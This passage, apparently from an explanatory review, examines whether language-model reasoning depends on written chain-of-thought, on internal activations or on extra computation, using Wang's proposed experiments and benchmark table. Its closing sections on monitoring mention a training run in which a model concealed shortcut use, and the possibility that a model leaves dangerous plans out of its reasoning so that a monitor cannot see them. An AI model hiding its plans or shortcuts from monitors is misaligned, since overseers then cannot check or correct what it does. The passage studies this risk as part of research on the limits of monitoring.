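Even on the pragmatic view, applying a result to new conditions requires causal assumptions. But the guarantees Joshi and colleagues want are rarely available, and they concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. A method that changes a reassuring 0% to a worrying 8% is worth using even if no one can fully explain it yet.

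### Text, activations or extra computation

Success on a task also can't show where in a model the reasoning happens. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, while scientists had not settled how to interpret such reasoning.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three hypotheses about what reasoning mainly depends on: the written text, activations that carry intermediate results, or the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens. A chain-of-thought prompt changes all three, so each hypothesis predicts that it will help. Wang therefore gives the most weight to interventions that keep the amount of computation equal, gives less to other interventions, and treats probes and correlations as only suggestive.

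Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions to separate the hypotheses. One is an unaltered baseline. In two others, researchers change the text. One of these changes a step that matters for the answer, and the other makes a change of similar size without relevant content. Two more compare a targeted change to the activations with a sham change that uses the same amount of computation. The last only adds computation, for instance by drawing more samples. Researchers decide in advance which results would favour which hypothesis.

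Wang also compared methods based on each of the three, at the same estimated cost, in three models:

| Questions | What the best method changed | Lead over the next best, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (school maths) | Activations | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents), with a required written plan | Text | 2.3 |
| MATH (harder maths problems) | Amount of computation | 3.4 |
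| HumanEval+ (programming) | No clear winner | 0.6 |

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion, which presents reasoning in the activations as a "default working hypothesis" for ordinary tasks, where nothing forces the model to use its written steps. The best evidence for such tasks comes from school maths, where disabling the chosen activations lowered scores by 8.6 points more than a sham change did. Scores there were also 4.9 points higher when those activations were kept and the text was corrupted than when the reverse was done. On HotpotQA, they were 1.9 points lower in the same comparison.

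Even the narrower conclusion needs careful wording. If the model computed some of those activations after writing part of the trace, keeping them also keeps whatever that text contributed. The activation methods' leads are small, and matching the methods on compute requires a judgement about how many written tokens a change to the activations counts as. The school maths result supports a sentence such as "in three models, methods that changed activations did slightly better than methods that changed the text, at the same estimated compute", but not the paper's title.

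### When a heuristic claim is enough

A heuristic claim can help researchers choose experiments long before anyone settles such questions. For example, the pruning hypothesis gives them a reason to test whether a model stays certain of its answer without the stated result. If the hypothesis is wrong, they have lost only the effort spent on an experiment.

Many abandoned steps in a trace can predict a wrong answer even if they don't cause it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm. The same signal can help choose among several answers. For both uses, researchers can measure how well the signal works on questions with known answers, so they don't need to know why it works.

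Anyone who uses a signal to predict a model's behaviour needs to repeat the measurement when the model changes. GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model responded very differently when Kang and colleagues altered a number in the models' traces, so a rule that works for one may fail for the other. Further training can also break the link between the signal and the behaviour, as it did in Google's small training run, where the model mentioned shortcuts less often but did not use them any less.

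Safety assurances are the hardest case because they usually cover situations that nobody has tested. A developer might argue that a monitor will catch dangerous plans because the model has to write them down. If this mechanistic claim is wrong, there may be no sign of the failure, because plans that the model leaves out of its written reasoning can't be checked against an answer key the way maths answers can.

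Lan and colleagues argue that organisations in fields such as medicine and finance can't rely on interpretability findings without a standard way to audit them. They propose tracing each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, but warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. An honest claim about the monitor might read, "In our tests of this model, the monitor caught 95 of 100 planted plans. We did not test plans the model had learned to leave out of its reasoning."
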